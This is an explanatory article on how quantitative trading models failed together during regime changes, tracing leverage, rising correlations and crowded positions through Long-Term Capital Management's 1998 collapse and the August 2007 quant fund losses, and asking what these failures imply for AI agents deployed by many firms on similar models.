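# What quantitative finance learned about model failure during regime changes, and what carries over to AI agents

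## How quantitative models bet, and what a regime change does to them

Quantitative finance uses statistical models, estimated from past data, to decide what to buy and sell and in what amounts. Firms have traded on such models for decades, often with nobody choosing the individual trades. They test the models at length before committing capital, and the models have usually worked, but a few times many of them failed together. The best-studied cases are the near-collapse of the fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, the losses of quantitative stock funds in August 2007, the flash crash of May 2010 and the model breakdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

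Well-tested automated trading systems, many of them built by competing firms, failed at the same moment. The reason matters beyond trading because firms of all kinds are now deploying AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to take actions through tools, over many steps, without a person approving each one. Agents also depend on models trained on past data, and different firms can build theirs on the same model. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined in November 2026 what happens to markets when many agents respond to similar information. Whether the lessons from finance apply to agents depends on what exactly went wrong there, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how a quantitative fund makes money.

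### From a signal to a portfolio

A fund starts with a signal, a number computed from today's data that in the past has tended to precede a price move. Real funds keep theirs secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, used a very simple public one as a stand-in. Each day the rule compares every stock's return on the previous day with the average return of all the stocks, then buys the laggards and sells the leaders in proportion to the gap:

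weight of stock i = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return of stock i − yesterday's average return)

Here N is the number of stocks. If the average stock rose 1% yesterday, a stock that rose 3% gets a negative weight, and one that fell 1% gets a positive weight of the same size. The bet is that prices overshoot and come partway back. This makes some economic sense because a laggard has often had more sellers than buyers, and whoever buys from them earns a little for doing so. The rule loses money when laggards keep falling.

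Before trading on a rule, a fund tests it on past data, which is called a backtest. Khandani and Lo backtested their rule on US stocks from 1995 to August 2007. In 2006 it covered about 3,760 stocks and gained an average of 0.15% a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary around their average) of 0.52%. A fund would have earned less, because the simulation leaves out trading costs. If daily results follow a bell curve, a rule with these figures loses money on nearly two days in five even when it is working as intended.

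An edge that thin pays only when the fund spreads it over a great many bets. In *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?*, Polakow and Gebbie (2018) consider an investor who calls 60% of bets correctly. The ratio of expected gain to risk is 0.2 for one bet, 0.45 for five and 0.90 for twenty, so it grows with the square root of the number of bets. They object that investors tend to count every separate bet, when the square-root rule holds for independent bets. Among 41 of the most liquid stocks in Johannesburg, they found no more than eight independent dimensions of movement.

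The fund sells short the stocks with negative weights. It borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. If it sells at $50 and buys back at $45, it gains $5 a share, less the borrowing fee. If it buys back at $60, it loses $10 a share, plus the fee. The potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

With purchases and short sales of equal size, the fund has a market-neutral portfolio. Suppose it owns $100 million of some stocks and has sold short $100 million of others. A 3% fall in the whole market costs it $3 million on the first group and brings in about $3 million on the second. What remains is the difference between the stocks the signal favoured and the stocks it rejected, which is the only thing the fund meant to bet on. (The "about" matters a little: the two sides cancel only if they respond equally to the market, and the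 fund has to estimate that from past data as well.)

### Leverage and margin

The remaining difference is small, so many funds enlarge it with leverage, holding positions worth more than their own capital. Khandani and Lo calculate the effect for the portfolio just described. Under the standard US margin rule, a fund needs $100 million of capital to support $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales. Its leverage is 2 to 1, and a $2 million profit is a 2% return. Securities dealers come under different rules and can sometimes hold the same portfolio with $25 million of capital. Their leverage is then 8 to 1, and a $2 million profit or loss is 8% of their capital.

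Hedge funds are private investment pools for wealthy people and institutions. They are free of the borrowing limits that bind ordinary mutual funds, and their leverage varies widely. After 1998 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, reviewed filings from some of them. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) reports that the large majority held assets of less than twice their capital. At least ten sizeable funds held more than ten times their capital, and the most leveraged held more than thirty times.

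A lender to such a fund holds collateral against the loan and revalues the positions at market prices. When losses reduce the fund's capital, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. If the fund with $25 million of capital and $200 million of positions loses $2 million, its remaining $23 million supports only $184 million of positions at a lender's limit of 8 to 1. Unless it can raise new money, it must close about $16 million of positions, or $8 for each dollar lost, even if the manager is quite sure they will recover. Traders call this deleveraging. The Working Group observed that margin calls also leave very little time to respond when prices are moving violently.

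### A bad draw and a changed regime

Quantitative models are expected to have losing days and even losing months. A regime change, by contrast, is a lasting shift in the relationships a model was fitted to, so that past data no longer describe the present. *Regime Changes and Financial Markets* (Ang and Timmermann, 2011) distinguishes such shifts from jumps, which are also abrupt but end immediately. In the models it reviews, each period's result comes from a distribution that depends on the current regime, and each regime has some probability of continuing into the next period.

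One of their illustrations has a good regime, where results average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a bad regime, where they average −2 with a standard deviation of 2. A result of −2 is the average in the bad regime, but in the good regime it is three standard deviations below average, and results that low occur about once in 740 draws. A fund that draws −2 in the good regime doesn't need to respond, because the next draw comes from the same favourable distribution. But if the regime has changed, the next draw will probably be bad too, and all the fund's estimates of its own risk are out of date.

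Real signals seldom give such a clean separation. With the 2006 figures for Khandani and Lo's rule, about three weeks in ten have at least three losing days out of five. If the edge vanished, so that the average daily return fell to zero while the swings stayed the same, half of all weeks would. A manager who has just had such a week has therefore learned very little about whether the edge is gone.

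Some regimes recur, as recessions and expansions do. Others are breaks, which Ang and Timmermann associate with new technology and with political or legal changes unlikely to be repeated. A longer history will give a model-builder earlier examples of a recurring regime, but it can't include a break that hasn't happened yet. A backtest checks a rule only against the regimes in its data, which is a good part of the reason a well-tested system can fail. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes its evidence from finance because regime changes are well documented there, but its theory covers any learned model whose conditions of use move away from its training data.

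In a bad stock market regime, average returns are low, volatility is high, and stocks move together more than usual. Ang and Bekaert found such a regime in US, British and German shares. The low returns hurt everyone who owns stocks, but the rise in correlation can be worse for a fund that relies on many small bets.

### When a hundred bets become two

Correlation runs from 0, for two bets whose results have no linear relation, to 1, for two that always gain and lose in step (it can also be negative, when one tends to gain as the other loses). Suppose a fund holds N bets of equal size, each with variance σ², the square of its standard deviation, and let ρ be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of their average result has two parts. The bets' own variances contribute σ²/N, which shrinks towards nothing as N grows. The pairs contribute ρσ²(N − 1)/N, which does not. Together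 they make

variance of the average = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

For completely uncorrelated bets the variance would be σ²/N. Asking how many uncorrelated bets would carry the same risk as the N correlated ones gives the effective number of independent bets:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The number of independent bets never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes. At a correlation of 0.05, a fund with ten thousand positions still has fewer than twenty independent bets.

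The fund with $25 million of capital could hold 100 positions of $2 million each, half of them bought and half sold short. If each position had a standard deviation of 1% a day, that would be $20,000.

| Average correlation of the bets | Effective number of bets | Standard deviation of the fund's daily result | As a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $0.20 million | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 17 | $0.49 million | 2.0% |
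| 0.5 | 2 | $1.42 million | 5.7% |

The fund makes no trades between the second and third rows, and each position is exactly as risky as before, but the portfolio's standard deviation nearly triples. The Working Group allowed for measuring leverage as either assets relative to capital or risk relative to capital. The fund's leverage is still 8 to 1 by the first measure but has nearly tripled by the second.

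The correlation that matters here is between the *profits* on the bets. A fall in the whole market cannot raise this correlation much in a market-neutral portfolio, because the short sales gain what the purchases lose. A large rise requires something that pushes down the stocks the fund owns and pushes up the ones it has sold short, such as other funds closing the same positions.

Measured correlations suggest that the example is plausible. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, found an average correlation of 0.32 among the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index between 2004 and 2007, so holding all 30 in equal amounts diversifies about as well as holding 2.9 independent stocks. They also followed twenty Dow stocks from 1973 to 2008, using a version of the measure that lets the investor choose the best weights. The equivalent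 number of independent stocks fell to about two around the crash of October 1987 and reached nearly seven in 1994. Finally, they calculated how a wrong estimate affects an investor who sizes bets for the fastest long-run growth. With a true correlation of 0.2, overestimating it did little damage, but an investor who assumed it was zero could end up steadily losing money.

Funds and banks commonly summarize their risk with a single figure called value at risk (VaR). This is the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days, such as 1 in 100. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. For the fund in the table, with correlation at 0.05 and results on a bell curve around zero, the 1-in-100 figure is about $1.1 million, so its manager should see two or three exceptions a year. If correlation rises to 0.5 but the VaR estimate is still based on the old data, exceptions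 occur about one day in five.

None of this need ruin an investor who has not borrowed. Ang and Bekaert calculated that ignoring regimes costs an internationally diversified investor with moderate risk aversion rather little. *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) reports substantial losses for people who hold risky assets through a bear market, but an investor without debts can usually choose to wait. At 8 to 1 leverage, the lender may force the fund to sell, and the losses that trigger margin calls are more common in the regime where the fund's risk estimate is wrong.

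### What AI agents do in firms

Older trading systems automated a single step, such as making a forecast or executing an order. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) sees agents as new because they can carry out the whole sequence of gathering information, interpreting it and acting on it. Gong also argues that their effect on markets will depend less on how intelligent each model is than on how varied the agents are, how tightly their actions affect one another and who supervises them. The argument is theoretical and Gong has not tested it as a whole, but its focus, like that of the table above, is on how the bets relate to one another.

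Few AI agents trade at present. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed what they called agents. Much of that is decision support, which leaves the action to a person and so falls outside the definition used here. Systems that can act within preset rules, which 46% of the firms had, come closer to it. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades or starting payments within the coming year. The most common kinds were coding and office-productivity agents.

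Such agents have no lender and will never face a margin call, but they also depend on past data. Where many firms use the same model, the agents' mistakes may be as correlated as the bets in the bottom row of the table. One fund's forced sale causes losses at other funds by moving the market price, and it is much less obvious what the equivalent of that price would be for agents.

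## Correlations that rise in a crisis: Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

The hypothetical fund's risk in the last section nearly tripled when the correlation of its bets rose from 0.05 to 0.5. In August 1998 correlations rose even more at a real hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in Connecticut. Its positions had typically shown correlations of 0.1 or less with one another. MacKenzie (2006), in *Arbitrage*, a study based on interviews with the fund's partners and their competitors, reports that these jumped to around 0.7. LTCM lost about nine-tenths of its capital in less than two months.

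The fund's leaders were about as well qualified as anyone in finance. The founder, John Meriwether, had run the bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, the most admired such group on Wall Street. The partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, two of the main developers of modern option pricing theory.

### A bet on two nearly identical bonds

LTCM specialized in convergence trades, which are bets that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. A simple one uses 30-year US government bonds. The newest bond is easier to sell than slightly older ones, many of which pension funds hold and rarely trade, so investors pay a little more for it and accept a lower yield. The difference in yield (the spread) was seldom much more than a tenth of a percentage point in the 1990s. When the government issues its next 30-year bond, the previous one should lose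 this premium. The fund buys the older, cheaper bond, sells the newer one short, and waits. If interest rates rise generally, it loses on one bond about what it gains on the other.

Suppose the fund buys $100 million of the older bond and shorts $100 million of the newer one, with yields around 6% and a gap of 0.1 points between them. A change of 0.1 points in yield moves the price of a 30-year bond by about 1.4%, so the fund gains roughly $1.4 million if the gap closes. That is a poor return on $100 million, but lenders would usually advance about 98% of the value of such bonds, taking the bonds as collateral. If the fund puts up $4 million of its own money, half of it as a reserve, the gain is 35% of that sum. If the gap first doubles to 0.2 points, the fund loses 35%.

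MacKenzie describes a real LTCM trade with similar proportions. It exploited a gap between government bond yields and the fixed rate on interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones. LTCM held a $5 billion position on $100–125 million of its own capital. It made $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7% of the position but about 30% of the capital.

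Many convergence trades must make money if the fund can hold them until the contracts expire. The partners knew that spreads could widen first, and required investors to leave their money in for at least three years. They couldn't ask the same of lenders, who revalued the positions every day.

The fund returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and just under 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which left $4.8 billion of capital. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, it apparently kept its positions at the same size. Its leverage therefore rose by more than half.

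### From Russia's default to the rescue

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the ruble and suspended payment on some of its debts. LTCM had little money in Russia and lost only modestly there. But investors elsewhere began to move into the safest and most easily sold assets, which traders call a flight to quality. As in the trade with the two bonds, LTCM usually owned the riskier or less easily sold asset and had sold the safer one short. When investors everywhere wanted the safer asset, spreads widened in many countries at once. The Working Group concluded that LTCM was diversified across markets but not very well diversified in strategy.

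Investors were nervous, and banks and funds that had lost money in Russia were selling other holdings to meet their lenders' demands. Some of those holdings were the same convergence trades that LTCM had made. On 21 August, swap spreads widened sharply in the United States and Britain, a merger that LTCM had bet on fell through, and the fund lost $550 million.

One of its smaller losses shows how odd the pattern was. Royal Dutch and Shell were two companies that divided the income of a single oil group in a fixed 60:40 ratio, so their share prices should have kept a fixed ratio too. In 1997 Royal Dutch traded at a premium of about 8%, and LTCM bet that this would shrink. During the crisis the premium at times exceeded 17%. Nothing in the oil business connects that premium with swap rates in London, yet both moved against LTCM in the same weeks. (The premium did vanish, in the spring of 2001.)

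LTCM could not sell enough to get out of its positions, because dealers who normally bought such assets offered absurd prices or stopped answering the phone, and the positions were very large for their markets. In a few futures markets, the fund held well over a tenth of all outstanding contracts. Even so, it wasn't short of cash at the end of August. MacKenzie puts its working capital at around $4 billion, including an unused credit line, and says its positions tied up $2.1 billion of that.

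LTCM then faced something like a bank run. On 2 September Meriwether wrote to the investors, reporting the August loss and inviting them to put in more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes. LTCM held a few "hurricane bonds", whose payouts depend on storm damage. Their price fell 20% that day, although hurricanes had become no more likely. LTCM's contracts traded so little that their market value was unclear, and the firms on the other side priced them for margin calls on the assumption that the fund would fail. This cost LTCM about $1 billion on stock-index options alone.

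| Date in 1998 | LTCM's capital | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion | |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion | down $0.7 billion in seven months |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion | down $1.8 billion in one month |
| 23 September, before the rescue | about $0.4 billion | down about $1.9 billion in just over three weeks |

At the end of August the fund still held over $125 billion of assets, more than 25 times its January capital and about 54 times its remaining capital. On 23 September, when the fund could have defaulted within hours, fourteen banks and securities firms met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of it. They did so to protect themselves. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would together lose $3–5 billion if it defaulted, as each rushed to close the same positions.

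### Why the risk estimates were too low

According to LTCM's risk model, the fund's annual return had a standard deviation of 14.5%, or about 4.2% a month. In August the fund lost 44% of its capital. That is more than ten monthly standard deviations, a loss that would almost never happen if returns followed a normal distribution.

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, uses value at risk to analyse the fund and concludes that LTCM severely underestimated its risk. Jorion blames the fund's reliance on short-term history and its concentrated bets. The Working Group also found that LTCM and others had estimated their models during more stable periods. Jorion also argues that, even with better data, a fund that uses the same estimates to measure its risk and to choose its positions will get a biased measure of that risk.

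The reason lies in the arithmetic of a convergence trade. If each bond's return has standard deviation σ and the two returns have correlation ρ, then the standard deviation of the difference between them is

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ at 10%, a correlation of 0.99 gives a trade with a standard deviation of 1.4%, and a correlation of 0.95 gives 3.2%. Suppose many pairs have a true correlation of 0.95, but some happen to show 0.99 in a few years of data. A manager searching for safe trades will pick those pairs and borrow the most against them because they look the safest. The portfolio then has more than twice the risk the model estimates, even though the calculations are correct.

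MacKenzie's interviews make it hard to blame the fund's losses entirely on naive modelling. The data showed correlations of 0.1 or less, but the partners deliberately used about 0.3 in their analyses. Before the crisis, the fund's actual volatility was 11%, below the 14.5% in the model. The partners had also worked through hypothetical disasters, such as a default by Italy, and had in effect bought insurance against that default.

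The rise in correlation explains only part of the loss. By the formula in the last section, an increase from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the risk of a portfolio of equal bets by at most 1.53, however many bets it holds. That would have raised LTCM's annual risk from 14.5% to about 22%, and a monthly loss of 44% would still be about seven standard deviations. The individual trades must also have swung much more than the model allowed for. LTCM had assumed that the dollar swap spread had an annual standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but the spread's average level rose by 0.23 percentage points between June–July and September. The fund needed high correlation *within* each pair of assets and low correlation *between* the trades, and it lost both in August 1998.

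### Leverage or imitation

The Working Group's main lesson was that LTCM had borrowed too much. Lenders competing for its business had allowed this, often without asking for collateral against possible future losses. Scholes later took a similar view, according to Risk.net's *LTCM had ‘too much risk to be sustainable’ says Myron Scholes*. Feridun (2005), in *Value at Risk*, instead attributes the failure primarily to the VaR system.

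MacKenzie accepts that LTCM would have survived without leverage, but he thinks leverage explains little about the failure, even though it was a necessary condition. In early 1998 LTCM's leverage was about 27 to 1, the same as the average of the five largest US investment banks at the end of that year. This comparison makes LTCM look somewhat safer than it was because, as the Working Group noted, a bank's trading desk can often draw on income from the bank's other businesses, and a hedge fund has none. MacKenzie proposes that those particular spreads widened so far because of imitation.

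By 1998 many banks and hedge funds were trying to repeat LTCM's success. They learned of its trades from gossip or by taking the other side, and often they found the same opportunities independently. Nobody else had LTCM's whole portfolio, but others collectively held much of it. In early July the new owner of Salomon Brothers closed the bank's US arbitrage desk, where Meriwether had once worked, and quickly sold off its positions. Everyone with similar trades lost money. After Russia's default more holders sold because their managers had become nervous or their investors were about to withdraw, and each sale added to the losses of those who remained. LTCM had expected wider spreads to attract buyers instead.

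A flight to quality and a crowd of sellers usually push prices the same way, so MacKenzie looked for cases where their effects should differ, such as swap spreads. Fear of bank failures should widen swap spreads everywhere, while selling by LTCM's imitators should widen them only where LTCM had bet that they would narrow.

| Country | LTCM gained if the swap spread | Average, June–July 1998 (% points) | Average, September 1998 (% points) | Rise |
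|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | narrowed | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| United States | narrowed | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Japan | (no overall bet) | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| France | widened | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Options on stock indices showed a weaker version of the same pattern. LTCM had sold long-dated options on American and European indices, and the annual volatility implied by their prices rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points. It rose by 4.7 points for the Japanese index, on which LTCM had sold no such options. MacKenzie had usable prices for nine of LTCM's thirteen main positions. All nine moved as the imitation account predicts, and five moved in ways that a flight to quality alone does not explain.

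This is good evidence, though it comes from interested parties. The price data are from JWM Partners, the fund that succeeded LTCM, and blaming the losses on imitators reflects better on LTCM than blaming them on its borrowing. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held. In September, some of the pressure also came from traders who anticipated LTCM's collapse, and their trades should have moved the same prices in the same direction.

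MacKenzie also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the terrorist attacks set off another flight to quality but JWM Partners, with broadly similar trades, had a flat month. Far less money was in such trades by then, perhaps a tenth as much by his interviewees' estimate. JWM also had lower leverage than LTCM, so the comparison can't separate the effect of imitation from that of leverage. The two explanations are compatible, because unleveraged holders would have had less reason to sell even in a crowded trade, and a leveraged fund without imitators could have waited for buyers. A fund can calculate its leverage from its own books, but to measure imitation it needs to know what others hold, a problem that returned in August 2007.

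### Do correlations really rise in a crisis?

After 1998 it became commonplace that all correlations go up in a crisis. Some of the evidence for this is a statistical illusion. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, show how it comes about with two stock markets, where the return y in one depends on the return x in the other:

y = α + βx + ε

Here β is the strength of the link and ε is everything else that moves the second market. Suppose x becomes much more volatile while β and the variance of ε stay the same. A larger part of the movement in y now comes from x, so the measured correlation goes up although the link is exactly as strong as before. If the calm-period correlation is ρ and the variance of x increases by a proportion δ, then

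measured correlation = ρ√[(1 + δ)/(1 + δρ²)]

If the variance of x increases tenfold (δ = 9), a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.7. To undo the effect, one takes the measured correlation r and computes

ρ = r/√[1 + δ(1 − r²)]

Forbes and Rigobon applied this to the Hong Kong crash of October 1997, comparing the month after it with the previous 21 months. The average correlation between Hong Kong and 27 other markets rose from 0.20 to 0.53, and the increase was significant for fifteen of them under the standard test. After the correction, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.32, and the increase was still significant only for Italy. They found similar results for the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the American crash of 1987.

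The correction makes the strong assumptions that shocks run only from x to y and that nothing else hits both markets at once. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia applied a more general test to the same Hong Kong crash and found a real change in the link for five of 17 countries. In a later review, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, Rigobon (2016) warns that two-way influence and omitted common causes, combined with changing volatility, produce biases that vary over time.

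The correction is little help to a leveraged fund, because the fund's losses depend on how its positions move together, whatever the cause. A correlation of 0.7 that comes from bigger shocks is as harmful as one that comes from a stronger link. The cause does matter when repairing the model. If only the size of the shocks has changed, the modeller can keep the old estimate of β and update the volatility, whereas a change in β itself is a regime change in the full sense.

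For LTCM, a rough calculation suggests that volatility was not the whole story. To lift a correlation from 0.1 to 0.7 without any change in the link, the variance of the driving market would have to increase about 95-fold, and its standard deviation nearly tenfold. Even the British swap spread did not become ten times as high. (The calculation is only indicative, since a spread's level is not its volatility and no single market drove all of LTCM's trades.)

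Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, show that correlation can appear to rise in volatile months even when it is constant. In their example, two markets have bell-curve returns and a constant correlation of 0.50. If the months are split in half by the size of the first market's move, in either direction, the correlation is 0.21 in the quiet half and 0.62 in the volatile half. To avoid this illusion, Longin and Solnik test large falls and large rises separately. Under the same assumptions, the correlation should be similar for both and shrink towards zero as the moves become more extreme.

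The data were monthly stock returns from 1959 to 1996 for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The overall correlation between the American and British markets was 0.52. For rises of more than 10 percentage points above the average month, it was 0.19, close to the 0.21 that a bell curve with constant correlation would give. For equally large falls, it was 0.68. When the cut-off was chosen separately for each market, the American market's correlation with the other four averaged 0.51 in large falls and 0.12 in large rises. The difference was statistically significant for every country except Japan.

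Higher volatility alone can't produce that asymmetry, so it must come from something about falling markets. Longin and Solnik point out that a model with distinct regimes, such as Ang and Bekaert's, can reproduce the pattern. Extreme months are rare (the British market had 19 falls beyond 10% in 38 years), so the individual figures are uncertain, but the direction was the same for all four pairs. *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, by Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman, used a different estimator designed to avoid the volatility bias and also found significantly higher correlation in extreme returns.

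These studies all cover national stock markets, which share a world economy. LTCM's trades were hedged against general market movements, but they still became more correlated with one another.

### Shocks from outside and from within

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) offer an explanation of how unrelated things come to move together. They call risk exogenous when the shock comes from outside the system, as a storm does, and endogenous when people inside the system create or amplify the shock through their own reactions.

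Their example is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that opened in June 2000 and swayed so badly that it had to close for over 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and the engineers had assumed that in a crowd these pushes would cancel out. The chance that a thousand people will fall into step by accident is practically zero. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge a little, everyone on it adjusted their footing at the same moment. That moved the bridge further, and they adjusted again. In later tests, the sway grew slowly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply with ten more.

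Endogenous risk arises whenever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Neither condition requires a price or a loan, so we can look for both among AI agents as well as traders.

In markets, the tools for measuring risk can cause firms to react in the same way at the same time. Suppose several banks each limit their value at risk (VaR) to a fixed amount. If measured volatility doubles, each bank's VaR doubles too, and each must sell about half its positions to get back under the limit. One bank could do this without much effect on prices. But if the banks hold similar assets and sell together, prices fall further, measured volatility rises again, and they have to sell more. Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk management to roulette, where past spins are a fair guide because bets don't affect the ball. They think a market in crisis is closer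 to poker, where players react to each other.

The role of VaR limits in 1998 is disputed. One trader told MacKenzie that some banks closed positions simply because they had reached their risk limits. Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* defends VaR against the backlash after the crisis and disputes that the new bank capital rules based on it made the crisis worse. Nervous managers and departing investors could also have forced much of the selling without any VaR rule. Danielsson and Shin's argument would still apply in that case, because it depends only on many holders reacting to the same losses.

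Russia's default was an outside shock, but traders' reactions to it caused much of the damage that followed. Traders had also been affecting the data for years before the crisis. LTCM estimated its correlations from five years of prices, when it and its imitators were mostly building up their positions, and their buying narrowed the spreads. Danielsson and Shin describe how the calm then encouraged traders to borrow more, which narrowed the spreads further. The models therefore had plenty of data on traders entering these positions, but almost none on them all trying to leave.

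## Many funds in the same positions: August 2007

MacKenzie had to infer what LTCM's imitators held from the movements of a few prices. When a similar failure hit US stocks nine years later, researchers had far more data, because American exchanges record every trade.

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative stock funds in history reported record losses. Khandani and Lo cite press reports that a Highbridge Capital Management fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Most of the worst-hit funds held market-neutral portfolios, so a falling market should not have hurt them much, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose on both 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began. Bonds, currencies and commodities showed no unusual moves on those days, and other types of hedge fund reported no major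 losses.

### A rule that loses when others have to sell

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' books, so they studied the week by simulating a rule that bought the previous day's losers and shorted the previous day's winners. The rule is useful because its returns react strongly to other investors' liquidations.

Suppose a fund must close a large portfolio over three days. On the first day it sells the stocks it owns, which fall relative to the rest of the market, and buys back the stocks it has sold short, which rise. The rule then buys the first group as losers and shorts the second as winners. On the second day the fund continues the same trades, so the rule loses money on both sides.

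The rule earns its usual small profit when such selling ends within a day and loses money when it lasts longer. Once the selling ends, its positions are in the stocks that have moved too far, so it should make an unusually large gain.

In the simulation, the rule lost 6.85% over three days, or 7.6 standard deviations using the 2006 standard deviation, and then gained 5.92% on the Friday. The table applies these returns to the fund with $25 million of capital from the first section. The fund's leverage is 8 to 1, four times the standard 2 to 1, so each return is multiplied by four.

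| August 2007 | Return of the rule | Return at 8 to 1 | Capital if the fund stays at 8 to 1 | Capital if it halves its positions on Thursday evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6, close | | | $25.0 million | $25.0 million |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | $23.8 million | $23.8 million |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.32% | $21.1 million | $21.1 million |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.44% | $18.7 million | $18.7 million |
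| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.68% | $23.2 million | $20.9 million |
| Four days together | | | down 7% | down 16% |

A fund that closed all its positions on Thursday evening would have lost 25% over the last four days of the week, while an investor who followed the same rule without the extra borrowing would have lost about 1%.

Even the fund that "holds on" in the fourth column sells a lot, because with $18.7 million of capital and a leverage limit of 8 to 1 it can support only $150 million of positions, compared with $200 million at the start. If its lender had let it keep the full $200 million throughout, it would have finished down less than 4%, but its leverage would have been 11 to 1 on Thursday evening, when lenders were most nervous.

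A manager deciding whether to cut positions on Thursday evening did not know what Friday would bring. Another day like Thursday would have left the fund at 8 to 1 leverage down 34% in total, and the fund that had halved its positions down 29%. Halving protected 4 or 5% of the original capital against a further slide but, as it turned out, gave up about 9%. That might still have been sensible for a firm that could not survive another loss. Khandani and Lo call the cuts both prudent and disastrous. They also report that many investors with longer horizons made money in August as a whole.

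News about the companies is an unlikely explanation for the losses, because it would have had to keep pushing hundreds of unrelated stocks in the same directions for three days and then mostly stop mattering on the fourth. The losses were also largest in the stocks that a fund using such a strategy would be most likely to trade. When Khandani and Lo split the stocks into ten groups by company size, several of the middle groups did worst, with three-day losses of up to 9.3%. The rule earns almost nothing on the largest companies, and the smallest are too hard to buy and sell in quantity.

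### Why the funds had borrowed so much

The rule's average daily profit had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. No real fund could have earned the 1995 figure, because it meant trading nearly 4,800 stocks every day at the high costs of the time. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to factors including growing competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. In the hedge-fund database they used, the two categories of stock fund closest to these strategies managed over $160 billion at the start of 2007.

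Investors had come to expect the old returns, and a manager could still produce them by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculated how much leverage the rule would need each year to match its expected return in 1998 at the standard 2 to 1:

leverage needed = 2 × (average daily return in 1998) / (average daily return in the year)

| Year | Average daily return of the rule | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
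|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.4 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 9.0 |

The 8 to 1 ratio in the worked example comes from the row for 2006. It was calculated for a simulated rule, so it doesn't show how much any particular fund had borrowed, though Khandani and Lo write that ratios between 4 and 10 to 1 were quite common among such funds.

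Calm markets made the extra borrowing look safe, as they had before LTCM's failure. Many of the strategies added to the calm by buying falling stocks and selling rising ones. Competition made it hard for any one manager to stop borrowing more. Even if all the funds had agreed to borrow less, each would have gained by breaking the agreement and showing better returns than its rivals.

Like some of LTCM's rivals, the funds could also arrive at similar positions independently. Quantitative managers test their ideas on the same historical data and find the same few patterns, such as the tendency of cheap stocks to do better than expensive ones. Many also used risk models from the same few vendors. By then, even managers with no quantitative model were screening stocks for some of the same features.

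In August 1998, while LTCM was failing, the same rule had shown no sign of stress. Khandani and Lo offer three reasons for the difference: in 1998 fewer firms ran both bond and stock strategies, less money followed these stock strategies, and the funds had probably borrowed less. They think all three are right to some degree.

### From one fund's sale to another fund's loss

According to Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis, somebody closed one or more large market-neutral portfolios in a hurry on 7 and 8 August, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. By Wednesday evening, a fund leveraged 8 to 1 had lost about 15% of its capital. Many managers then cut their positions before Thursday's opening, some by choice and some because they had hit their lenders' limits. These cuts caused Thursday's losses, which gave other managers a reason to cut.

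On Thursday the S&P 500 fell too, by nearly 3%. Khandani and Lo suspect that ordinary stock funds were reducing risk by then, but there was also news that day that the French bank BNP Paribas had stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments.

They illustrate the mechanism with a deliberately silly strategy. Every US stock has an identification number. Imagine that several large funds buy all the stocks with odd numbers and short all those with even numbers, and that one fund suddenly has to close its positions. The others lose money in proportion to the size and speed of its exit, whatever they believe about the stocks. A fund that buys only stocks with prime numbers also loses, because nearly all primes are odd.

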